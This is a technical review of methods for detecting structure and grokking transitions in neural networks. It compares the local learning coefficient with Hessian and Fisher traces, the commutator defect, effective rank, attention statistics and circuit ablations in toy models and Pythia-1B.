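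Harwani also constructs a memorising and a generalising solution with exactly the same trace. The task is to multiply the first two of $d$ inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The memorising network uses one neuron for each training example. The generalising network can use just four, one for each combination of the two inputs that matter. The table shows the case of ten inputs, 100 training examples and a scale of 1 for the weights. The ranks and values of λ come from counting the directions that change the outputs on the training examples, assuming that any spare neurons are inactive:

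| Measure | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 |
| Hessian rank | 100 | 36 |
| λ | 50 | 18 |
| Squared weight norm | 9,200 | 16 |

The Hessian trace is the same for both networks because it averages the curvature over examples, and every example contributes the same amount in both. The LLC is lower for the generalising network because its examples share neurons and so constrain fewer directions. This is the clearest case for using the LLC over the trace, although the Hessian rank and the weight norm also separate the two solutions.

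If SAM flattened a network without making it generalise, the Hessian trace would fall. The exact λ has an advantage over the trace here, but an estimated LLC might also fall, because a sampler with strong localisation returns something close to a multiple of the trace.

### The order of two gradient steps

A different curvature signal may give earlier warning. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, studied the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. To compute it, one takes two batches of training data, $A$ and $B$, and starts from the current weights. One copy of the network takes a step on $A$ and then on $B$, while another takes them in the opposite order. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the resulting weights, $g_A$ and $g_B$ the initial gradients and $\eta$ the step size, the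 defect is

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

The first step changes the gradient used for the second by an amount that depends on the Hessian. For small steps, the difference between the two end points is about $\eta^2(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians. Where the loss has no curvature, the order of the steps doesn't matter and the defect is zero. One measurement takes four gradients, and Xu used the median of nine measurements, so the defect requires much less compute than the trace or the LLC.

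However, the defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. Suppose there is one weight, both batches have a curvature of 1, and their gradients are 2 and 1. The defect is $|2-1|/(2\times1) = 0.5$. If the gradients shrink to 0.2 and 0.1 while the curvature stays the same, the defect becomes 5. It can therefore rise because the network has nearly fitted its training data and its gradients have become small.

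### How much warning the defect gives

Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97. The networks grokked on four of the operations and never did on the other two. The defect counts as a warning of grokking when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. At the main learning rate, the warning came before test accuracy reached 90% in all 12 grokking runs, by 600 to 1,600 steps, or 1,117 on average. The networks took roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps to grok.

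In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) extended the test to two other tasks. SCAN requires the network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck requires it to track how many brackets are open.

| Task | Runs in the fit | Lead at the slowest learning rate, as a share of time to grok | Exponent relating lead to time to grok |
|---|---|---|---|
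| Modular arithmetic | 43 | 95% | 1.27 |
| SCAN | 11 | 97% | 1.18 |
| Dyck | 14 | 96% | 1.13 |

An exponent above 1 means the lead grows faster than the time to grok. Xu takes this as a sign that the warning is most useful in slow runs, but any signal that appears early and at roughly the same step in every run would produce the same pattern. For example, a signal that always appeared at step 1,000 would give a 50% lead for a network that grokked at step 2,000 and a 99% lead for one that grokked at step 100,000.

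The SCAN runs are close to this case. The alarm went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at steps 1,000 and 1,500, but one run grokked at step 1,800 and the other at step 16,000. The alarm is therefore a poor guide to when the network will generalise. It would be useful to compare the alarm with the step at which training accuracy reaches its maximum, which also comes before grokking and takes no extra compute.

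The alarm's lead over grokking also depends on how grokking is defined. In one Dyck run, the alarm went off at step 200. The lead was 2,700 steps when Xu required 98% accuracy at three evaluations in a row, but only 400 steps when Xu counted the first crossing of 95%.

The more serious problem is false alarms. In the two modular operations that never grokked, the defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value, well above the tenfold threshold. It rose at least 500-fold in the operations that grokked, but Xu notes that the two groups overlap early in training and separate only in hindsight. Operations that normally grok also showed a comparable rise when trained without weight decay, though they did not generalise. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives because none of the six runs without weight decay grokked. But a false positive would be an alarm in one of those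 runs, so the absence of grokking doesn't rule them out.

### What the interventions show

Xu also tested whether the curvature behind the defect causes grokking. In modular arithmetic, Xu kept only the part of each gradient in a 16-dimensional subspace, built from the main directions in which the weights had moved in an earlier run. None of the 12 networks then generalised. But a random subspace of the same size also prevented grokking, so this shows only that 16 dimensions are too few. Weaker versions are more informative, because removing three quarters of the gradient outside the learned subspace delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while random subspaces at intermediate strengths changed the timing by less than 50 steps.

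Pushing the weights along the commutator direction had no effect in modular arithmetic, where all 27 networks grokked around step 3,200, about the usual time. On Dyck, a similar push cut the time to grok from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, but on SCAN it prevented grokking within the training budget. Xu reports that adding milder noise on SCAN sped up grokking by 32%, but the network grokked at about step 8,500, only about 10% sooner than the fastest of the three unmodified runs.

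These results suggest that grokking requires movement outside a small set of directions. They don't show that a larger defect causes grokking, since increasing the defect has different effects on different tasks.

### Comparing lead times fairly

Xu did not compute an LLC on any of these runs, so there is no evidence on whether the defect rises before the LLC peaks. Cullen and colleagues do not give a lead time in epochs for their LLC and trace peaks either. A peak is harder to use as a warning than a threshold, because one can recognise it only after the curve has started to fall. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, describing the LLC stages that Hoogland and colleagues found as retrospective detection.

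Lead times mean little without false-alarm rates, since lowering the threshold makes any detector trigger earlier. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both for a different signal, tested on five new runs that grokked and twelve that did not. The same procedure would work for the defect, the Hessian trace and the LLC. One could compute all three at the same checkpoints of Xu's networks, including those for the two operations that never grok, and set each threshold on separate runs. With 290,000 weights per network, the sampling would be feasible.

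## How does the learning coefficient compare with effective rank and attention statistics, and does it give false alarms?

The commutator defect rose in networks that never grokked, and the LLC may also change when no circuit forms. Hoogland and colleagues say most of their LLC stages coincide with known changes, and the others could be false alarms or undiscovered structure. Toy models of superposition avoid this ambiguity because they are small enough for researchers to see everything the models have learned.

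### Polygons in the plane

Researchers at Anthropic introduced these models in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analysed a version that compresses six input numbers into two and then reconstructs all six. The model's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$, where $W$ is a 2×6 weight matrix and $b$ is a vector of six biases.

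Each input feature has its own column of $W$, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. Only two features fit without interference, on perpendicular arrows. But if only one feature is active at a time, the network can store more of them. Arrows more than 90 degrees apart produce negative interference, which the ReLU sets to zero, and negative biases cancel some of the positive interference. Chen and colleagues showed that arrangements in which the arrows form a regular polygon are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They also calculated the exact λ for several of them:

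| Arrangement | λ | Loss | Effective rank of $W$ | Squared norm of $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 7 | 0.0687 | 2 | 6.85 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 8.5 | 0.0618 | 2 | 6.85 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 | 2 | 10.46 |

The last two columns follow from Chen and colleagues' arrow lengths, with the pentagon's sixth arrow at zero. The λ values come from counting weights. The network has 18 weights, and rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so the hexagon constrains 17 directions and has λ = 8.5. In the first pentagon, the sixth output is always zero, so its two arrow weights and its bias can shift slightly without effect. This leaves 14 constrained directions and λ = 7. The Hessian rank is exactly 2λ at these three points, so it would show the same changes.

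Chen and colleagues then trained networks from a starting point near a square. The loss stayed flat between sudden drops, which happened as the network moved from one arrangement to another, for example from a square to a pentagon. The estimated LLC jumped up at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Both the LLC and the loss therefore detect these transitions, and the loss needs no sampler, but the LLC also shows that each new solution is less degenerate than the last. In a second experiment with 400 training runs, some estimates were negative at the most degenerate arrangements, although the estimates were still in the correct order.

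The exact values also predict that a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points, and Chen and colleagues found the switch between 600 and 700 by sampling. However, they never saw ordinary training make this switch. The LLC can therefore explain why a Bayesian learner prefers one solution without predicting which transitions a training run will go through.

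### What effective rank can register

Effective rank measures how many singular values of a matrix matter. One common version is the participation ratio,

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_k a_k\right)^2}{\sum_k a_k^2},$$

where the $a_k$ are the squared singular values. If the two values for $W$ are equal, $R = 2$. If they are 1 and 0.51, $R = 1.81$, because the arrows extend further in one direction than in the other.

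The arrows of a regular polygon spread equally in both directions, so the effective rank is 2 for a square, a pentagon and a hexagon. It can change while the network moves between these shapes, but it can't show which shape the network has reached. The LLC and the weight norm both separate the first pentagon from the hexagon, and the loss separates all three arrangements in the table.

In other networks, the rank determines λ. Lakkapragada trained linear networks that multiply an input of 100 numbers by two matrices, with an inner layer of width $r$. The 100×100 matrices of rank $r$ form a surface of dimension $r(200-r)$, so λ is half that, or 950 for $r = 10$ and 1,800 for $r = 20$. The estimates followed a curve of this form, with fitted coefficients 13–14% too low. If a network is known to be of this type, one can count the nonzero singular values instead of running a sampler.

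Lakkapragada also found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the estimated LLC and the rank of the data in nonlinear autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it. This is weaker evidence of a link because the autoencoders' narrowest layer was as wide as the data's rank, so the number of weights also grew linearly with the rank and could explain the trend.

When a network has spare units, the learning coefficient λ can vary while the rank stays the same. In Muta and Imaizumi's example with one spare hidden unit, the product of the weight matrices has rank 1 in all three settings, but λ is higher in one of them.

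### A test with twenty seeds

In 2026, one researcher tested the LLC on a toy model of superposition and described the results in an informal forum post. The known event was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. Of 20 training runs that differed only in random seed, only about a quarter showed a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

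This is weak evidence that the LLC detects the jump, because the LLC generally rises as these models learn and the jump comes late in training. If the LLC rose steadily and the jump came 80% of the way through a run, the LLC at the jump would be higher than at 80% of randomly chosen points, even if the jump had no effect on it. A better test would compare the LLC at the jump with the LLC at nearby checkpoints, or at the same steps in runs that didn't jump.

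The number of runs is also small. Even if the LLC was higher at the jump in all five clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for how often this happens would extend down to 48%.

This comparison can't show whether the LLC or effective rank is better at detecting structure, because the event is defined as a jump in effective rank. Effective rank detects it by construction, just as the LLC detects every stage boundary in the language model because the LLC defines those boundaries. The comparison only tests whether the LLC follows effective rank. According to the post, the network's features emerged much earlier, around step 700, while the LLC effect coincided with the late jump. If the event of interest is the emergence of features, this is a missed detection.

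### Is a larger drift a false alarm?

The post's strongest objection to the LLC comes from varying the sparsity, the probability that an input feature is zero. The author measures the LLC's "drift", meaning how much the estimated LLC changes during training, regardless of when, but gives no formula for it. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network stores exactly two features, so there is no superposition and no jump in rank. Drift was still about three times larger there than at 0.7, the main setting. The author concludes that drift mostly reflects general changes during training and is useful only alongside other measures, such as effective rank.

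The result shows that a large change in the LLC is not evidence of a rank jump, but it doesn't establish that the LLC gave a false alarm. One reason is that the network at sparsity 0.3 still learns to store two features, which should change the LLC. The network is a control for superposition, but not for learning in general.

Second, LLC estimates at different sparsities are hard to compare. In *Toy Models of Superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis trained 4,000 of these models at ten sparsities, with 200 seeds for each of two kinds of starting point. They warn against comparing LLC estimates across sparsities. The change in sparsity alone could also produce much of the threefold difference. A feature is active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% at 0.7, so the curvature along weights that matter only when that feature is active is about 2.3 times larger at 0.3. If the sampler's settings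 make the LLC estimate roughly proportional to the Hessian trace, the estimate scales by the same factor.

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires a rule for when the LLC has detected something, and runs in which nothing happened. The rate is especially important here because few runs have clean jumps. For example, if a quarter of runs have a jump, and a rule triggers in 90% of those and 30% of the rest, half of its alarms are false. The roughly 15 runs without a clean jump would be a natural control, but the post does not report how often the LLC rose in the same way in them.

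How researchers identify transitions also affects the result. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints in each of 60 superposition runs to test whether changes in free energy predict the time between transitions. A transition was any stretch of the smoothed loss curve that accounted for at least 10% of the total fall in loss. The fitted trend sloped upwards with this rule but downwards with a simpler rule that didn't smooth the curve, so Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive.

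The LLC can rise or fall as a network develops new structure. In these toy models, it rises when the network reaches a better arrangement. In *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, it falls as the model learns more structured solutions, such as attention heads that specialise. A rule that accepts both rises and falls will detect more real events but also give more false alarms.

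### Attention statistics during grokking

Attention statistics take little extra compute, because a transformer already calculates its attention weights when it processes an input. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) proposed two such measures and tested them mainly on four-layer transformers with eight heads per layer that learn addition modulo 97.

The first is the average similarity between the attention patterns of different heads in the same layer. It rose from 0.93 to 0.995 near the time of grokking, then fell to about 0.88.

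The second measure is the attention-entropy spread. A head's attention entropy is 0 if it attends to a single token and about 1.10 if it attends equally to all three tokens in these inputs. The spread is the standard deviation of this entropy across the heads in a layer, averaged over the layers. If four of the eight heads have an entropy of 0 and the other four have 1.10, the spread is 0.55. Computing both measures every ten steps added about 3% to the training time.

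Verma compared the attention-entropy spread with the LLC at 11 checkpoints from one training run. The correlation was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.82. Verma describes the two measures as complementary, but the interval is too wide to support this:

- At −0.20, the LLC would tend to fall slightly when the spread rose.
- At 0, there would be no linear relationship between them.
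- At 0.82, one measure would account for about two thirds of the variation in the other, and the spread could be a useful substitute for the LLC.

If the correlation stayed at 0.46, about 100 independent checkpoints would narrow the interval to between 0.29 and 0.60. More checkpoints from the same run would help less, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. For the same reason, the reported interval for 11 checkpoints is probably too narrow. Verma saved checkpoints from four other seeds, so extending the comparison to them would require only more sampling.

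The correlation is also very weak evidence about whether either measure detects grokking, because most of the checkpoints come long after the network has generalised. The heads' attention patterns converge between epochs 100 and 200, close to the time of grokking, but the checkpoints are at epochs 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, and then every 2,500 epochs up to 20,000.

The attention-entropy spread also gives false alarms. In 15 networks trained on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise, its peak still averaged 0.087. Verma found peaks of a similar size in networks with very narrow heads that learned addition, although the difference was statistically significant.

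Verma also tested whether measurements at epoch 1,000 could predict if a network would generalise and continue to do so. A classifier that used attention statistics, weight norm, weight decay and several other features scored 0.80 on new runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was below the 0.85 threshold Verma had set in advance. The classifier relied more on the weight norm than on either attention measure.

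### Spectral measures at the same checkpoints

Verma computed two further measures at the 11 checkpoints but did not report their correlation with the LLC. One is the participation ratio of the heads' attention patterns, which is an effective rank for a layer's eight heads. Averaged over the layers, it fell from about 7.0 at epoch 100 to 5.3 at epoch 500 and 2.8 at epoch 20,000, with several reversals. The patterns became concentrated in fewer directions, but much of this change happened after grokking.

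The other measure is an exponent that describes the distribution of the weight matrices' singular values, and it is lower when a few values are far larger than the rest. Prakash and Martin had used it to detect the late collapse of test accuracy in networks that had already generalised. In Verma's run, the exponent fell from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500 and stayed low. The drop came near the start of grokking, so someone using it to warn of the late collapse would have raised the alarm thousands of epochs early.

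### Feature counts, loops and refitted readouts

A count of the features that a network uses has a much higher correlation with the LLC. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into separate features. They then compute each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

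$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6.

In toy models of superposition, where the correct feature count is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. Bereska and colleagues then applied it to a network that groks addition modulo 53 and found a correlation of 0.908 with the LLC. The feature count dropped sharply at the transition, around epoch 60, while the LLC fell more smoothly and started earlier. In this experiment, the feature count therefore dates the transition more precisely, but the LLC may give an earlier sign of it. Both curves trend strongly over training, so they could correlate highly even if they measure different things. Training a sparse autoencoder also takes more work than computing an attention statistic.

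The table sets the attention-entropy spread and the feature count beside two measures from studies that did not estimate an LLC:

| Measure | Timing relative to generalisation | Result when the network doesn't generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-entropy spread (Verma) | Largest changes come afterwards | Also rises with random labels |
| Feature count (Bereska and colleagues) | Drops at the transition | Not reported |
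| Loops in the embeddings (Tang and colleagues) | Rise at the transition | Signal disappears |
| Refitted readout (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan) | More than 3,000 steps earlier | Not reported |

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) looks for loops in the token embeddings. A network that adds by rotation places the numbers around circles, so a prominent loop should appear when this structure forms. The paper's measure, averaged over five seeds, stayed near 0.08 while the network memorised and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 when it generalised. The pattern was the same for three moduli. Analysing each model took about two minutes, and training it took eight to ten.

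Tang and colleagues also ran a kind of control that most of the LLC studies lack, shuffling an increasing share of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still grokked and the loop measure rose with test accuracy. With 20% or more, the network did not generalise in 60,000 steps and the loop signature disappeared. However, the measure works because modular addition is cyclic, and its results on images of handwritten digits were diffuse and harder to interpret.

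The clearest lead time comes from Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using a modified optimiser that takes steps of fixed length. At regular points, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. They kept this layer out of the network, so it did not affect training.

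In all 20 runs, the refitted layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The training loss varied by less than 8% over the same window, which the researchers chose before the runs. The hidden features were therefore good enough to generalise long before the network's output layer used them properly. The refit takes one linear regression per checkpoint and requires no knowledge of the circuit, but it needs held-out pairs with correct answers.

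A more complicated measure does not necessarily give an earlier warning than the weight norm. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) compares how close each training example's outputs are to those of its own class with how close they are to those of the whole training set. The average ratio rose before validation accuracy did in a network that learned addition modulo 37, but the weight norm gave a slightly earlier signal in the same run.

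## With a verified circuit in a language model, does the learning coefficient add anything to Fisher information?

Researchers had estimated LLCs for large language models before, but without a known circuit to compare them with. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but an estimate for a whole model can't show whether the LLC responds to a particular circuit. Ji and colleagues first found a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B by intervening on the network. They then measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 checkpoints, and computed the Fisher information at the same places. This let them separate the contribution of curvature to an LLC estimate from anything else the estimate adds.

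### A circuit found without geometry

The task uses strings of nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ] {", the only closing bracket that can come next is "}". An algorithm can solve this with a stack, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses the latest entry when one closes. The correct closing bracket matches the latest entry.

Pythia-1B learned the task only partly. At positions where a closing bracket came next, the final model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. In another 31% of cases it predicted an opening bracket, which is usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

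To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues set the output of each component to zero and recorded the damage. They also started from an ablated model and restored components until it regained 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Further tests assigned roles to 26 components in five stages:

1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in layers 1 to 5 update the stack.
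3. Five later heads read the type of the most recent unclosed bracket.
4. The MLP in layer 11 converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

The evidence for the stack is strong. The second-stage components write the stack into 24 directions of the model's internal activations. Removing those directions from the components' outputs cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

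The circuit changed during training, as the induction heads in Xu's models did. On a version of the task with two bracket types, one head in layer 7 mattered most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and a third at the end. The 26 components therefore describe the trained model better than they do any earlier checkpoint.

### Drawing weights where the predictions hold

Instead of the ordinary loss, Ji and colleagues measured how far a change in one component's weights moves the model's predictions away from the checkpoint's own:

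$$K_c(u) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta(u)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the change in the weights of component $c$, $\theta_*$ is the checkpoint, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. One unit of $u$ moves a weight by the typical size (root mean square) of the weights in its matrix.

They defined a region around each checkpoint in which the model still makes nearly the same predictions. A draw is in this region if the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

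The draws were random Gaussian displacements, each used with both signs. Ji and colleagues estimated an LLC from them by giving more weight to draws with lower loss, as SGLD's target distribution does. They computed one estimate with the actual divergence and another with its quadratic approximation $\frac12 u^\top F_c u$, where $F_c$ is the component's Fisher information. Because both estimates use the same draws, any difference between them comes from the parts of the loss that the quadratic leaves out.

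This gives four measures for each component:

| Measure | What it is | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | Total curvature over the component's weights | Steeper loss in any direction |
| Gain Fisher | Curvature when one scales the component's whole output up or down | A larger output, or later layers that respond to it more |
| Large-temperature count | The quadratic formula for the estimated LLC, evaluated at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$ | More directions with curvature above about one millionth |
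| Quartic part | The average fourth-order term of the loss | Loss that rises faster than a parabola |

The count is named for a large inverse temperature $\tau$, written $n\beta$ in other studies. The radius $r$ is the typical size of a displacement.

Ji and colleagues isolated the quartic part by evaluating the divergence at two distances in the same direction. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\frac12u^2 + cu^4$. At distance $r$ it is $\frac12r^2 + cr^4$, and four times its value at distance $r/2$ is $\frac12r^2 + \frac14cr^4$. Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels the quadratic terms and leaves $\frac34cr^4$, which gives $c$.

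Within the region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. When the displacements averaged 2.5% of a weight's typical size, the loss differed from the quadratic approximation by a median of 0.04%. The difference was 0.65% at 10% and about 10% at 40%, where many draws had left the region. At $\tau r^2 = 10^4$, the quartic part was a median of 0.03% of the estimated LLC. So in this model, the Fisher information almost entirely determines an LLC estimate from draws that preserve the predictions.

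### Which measures follow causal effect?

Ji and colleagues compared these measures with the effect of ablation, which they measured as the divergence between the model's predictions before and after setting a component's output to zero. At the final checkpoint, they also estimated an LLC for each component with a Metropolis sampler, which avoids SGLD's numerical errors. These estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. But the estimates had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so the trace would have done just as well at these settings.

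The more relevant test for detecting circuit formation is whether a measure changes when a component's causal effect changes. For each component, they took the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and correlated the ranks of the two series, after removing what the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step could explain. For the last three measures in the table, they also controlled for the Fisher trace. The table gives the median across components, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

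| Measure | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | Other 118 components | Compared with the model-wide ablation trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic part | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | Not reported |

The Fisher trace follows causal effect moderately well, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement on new strings for 33 components and found a correlation of 0.55 on both the original and new strings. However, much of the agreement is not specific to a component, since the correlation hardly changed when they replaced each component's ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model (last column). The traces of different components also rise and fall together, with a median correlation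 of 0.91 between pairs. A jump in one head's trace is therefore weak evidence that this particular head is taking on a role.

One reason is that a component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took the component's own weights, the earlier layers and the later layers from different checkpoints. Later layers accounted for 44% of the attributed change in the trace, earlier layers for 35% and the component's own weights for 21%. The traces rose late in training because the components' inputs changed. Changes in the components' own weights alone would have lowered the traces slightly. The same problem should affect any LLC estimate that behaves like a multiple of the trace, even one restricted to a single head.

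The gain Fisher does much better and is specific to each component. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation between the Fisher trace and ablation fell to 0.07. This success is partly expected, because scaling a component's output by slightly less than one is a small ablation, so the gain Fisher mostly shows that small ablations predict complete ones. It is also easy to compute, with a few forward passes per component and no sampler.

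### What the count adds to the trace

The large-temperature count is the measure most similar to the LLC, because it reflects how many directions the model's predictions constrain. Its correlation with ablation was 0.40 after controlling for the trace, so it contains information that the trace does not. It was also largely specific to the component. These results support the idea that counting constrained directions tracks a component's role better than summing their curvature.

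But the count failed on the 26 circuit components, where the correlation was only 0.09. The gap also appeared within heads and within MLPs, so the circuit's different mix of the two doesn't explain it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows mainly along directions that the predictions already constrain. Steepening those directions raises the trace but barely changes the count.

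This is a serious weakness in a circuit detector, because the count can miss the strengthening of an existing circuit. It might still detect when a component first acquires constrained directions, but the study can't test this well because the bracket circuit formed gradually, with no clear starting step.

The result also depends on the threshold. At $\tau r^2 = 10^3$, where only steeper directions contribute fully, the correlation for all components fell from 0.40 to 0.10. There is no natural threshold, because the count keeps growing as the threshold falls.

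Whether the LLC adds anything to Fisher information therefore depends on which quantity one means. The count adds something to the Fisher trace, but it can't add anything to the full Fisher spectrum because Ji and colleagues computed it from that spectrum. Computing the spectrum also took a lot of compute, with 128 Hessian–vector products per component and about 2.8 million in the whole study.

### Groups and pairs

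When components are redundant, theory predicts that a joint LLC can detect something single-component measures miss. The eight first-layer heads can be used to test this. On the four-type task at step 32,000, removing all eight at once reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08.

Changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the single-ablation effects (0.71) but not with changes in the joint-ablation effect (0.03). At the final checkpoint, a joint LLC estimate for all eight heads was 5.8% lower than the sum of their separate estimates (3.90 against 4.14), which shows that some heads constrain the same directions. But the quadratic formula predicts this gap, so it is not evidence of an effect beyond curvature.

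Pairs of components provided clearer evidence of such an effect. Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of two components together and measured the part of the change in predictions that neither component could produce alone. They call this quantity interaction curvature, and it can differ between pairs with the same Fisher information. For 43 pairs from the circuit, its median correlation with the non-additive part of the effect of ablating both components was about 0.15 on three new batches, compared with 0.05 for matched control pairs. These correlations control for the pair's Fisher information. This small but repeatable effect shows that higher derivatives of the loss contain some information about circuits. Neither the usual LLC estimator nor the exact λ measures interaction curvature, so this isn't a result about the LLC.

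### SGLD leaves the region

Ji and colleagues also ran the usual SGLD estimator on every component at every checkpoint, then checked how far the chains had travelled. They did the check for five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each setting:

| Settings | Median movement, relative to a weight's typical size | Chains that ended inside the region | Full model's loss at the final checkpoint (1.38 without sampling) |
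|---|---|---|---|
| Original sweep, with very weak localisation | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard, $\gamma = 100$, step size $10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, $\gamma = 100$, step size $10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very strong, $\gamma = 10^6$, step size $10^{-7}$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the loss is close to 10.83 nats, which is what guessing uniformly over the model's 50,304 possible tokens would give, so the chains had destroyed nearly everything the model had learned. The damage came from the noise added at each step, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt\eta$. After 160 steps of size $2.5\times10^{-5}$, the noise had moved a weight by about 0.06, several times the size of a typical weight in these tests. The gradient was about a hundred thousand times smaller than the noise at each step.

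The standard settings caused a different error. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, the gradient was strong enough to train the model on the small batch of brackets, and the loss fell below the checkpoint's. Most of the LLC estimates were therefore negative, with a median of −172.

Stronger localisation doesn't solve the problem. Holding the weights within 5% of their typical size requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, and at that strength the chain samples a Gaussian cloud that doesn't depend on the loss. This is why Ji and colleagues restricted the draws to the region directly.

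### What the distant draws measure

Estimates from chains that leave the region still contain some information. At the final checkpoint, the SGLD ranking placed all eight first-layer heads in the top 23 of 144 components, although removing most of these heads one at a time had little effect for much of training. The SGLD estimate also followed the network's learning of one stack variable, the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket. Ji and colleagues tracked this variable with a linear probe, a simple model trained to read it from the network's activations.

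However, the agreement was in the slow trend, not the timing. After controlling for the model's loss, weight scale and training step, the median correlation with the probe was 0.46 for the values themselves but 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, which matter more for determining when a circuit formed.

Weight size explains part of the trend, because the noise has the same absolute size at every checkpoint and so does more damage when the weights are small. The inverse of the typical weight size had a correlation of 0.51 with the probe after adjustment. The SGLD estimate reached 0.61 after a similar adjustment, but fell to 0.46 after also controlling for weight size. The weights alone could therefore provide much of the signal needed to track this variable's development.

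The quartic part helps explain the rest. Its correlation with the SGLD estimate was 0.50 after controlling for the Fisher trace, whereas the trace itself had almost none (−0.07). This suggests that distant draws reflect a real higher-order effect beyond curvature. But the quartic part follows a trend that nearly all components share, and it was slightly lower in components with larger causal effects, so it does not identify the components that perform the computation.

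### What this means for earlier estimates

The estimated LLC is $n\beta$ times the draws' average rise in loss, so dividing a published estimate by $n\beta$ gives that rise. In the two-layer language model, the estimate rose by 49 in the first 6,500 steps, with $n\beta$ at about 23. If it started near zero, the draws at step 6,500 had an average loss about 2.1 nats higher than the checkpoint's. The model had improved by 3.55 nats since the start of training, so the draws would have lost more than half of that improvement. They would fall far outside the region that Ji and colleagues used.

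The earlier findings still hold. The LLC curves of individual heads in the two-layer model separated the induction heads from the others, whatever the sampler measured. But the explanation is in doubt, because these estimates may show how a network responds to large random changes in its weights, instead of how the volume of nearly equivalent weight settings shrinks close to the checkpoint.

The estimate's dependence on the localisation strength $\gamma$ is consistent with this concern. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the final estimate for one trained network had a log-linear relationship with $\gamma$. The quadratic formula predicts strong dependence of this kind when most directions are nearly flat, because making $\gamma$ ten times smaller can then raise the estimate almost tenfold.

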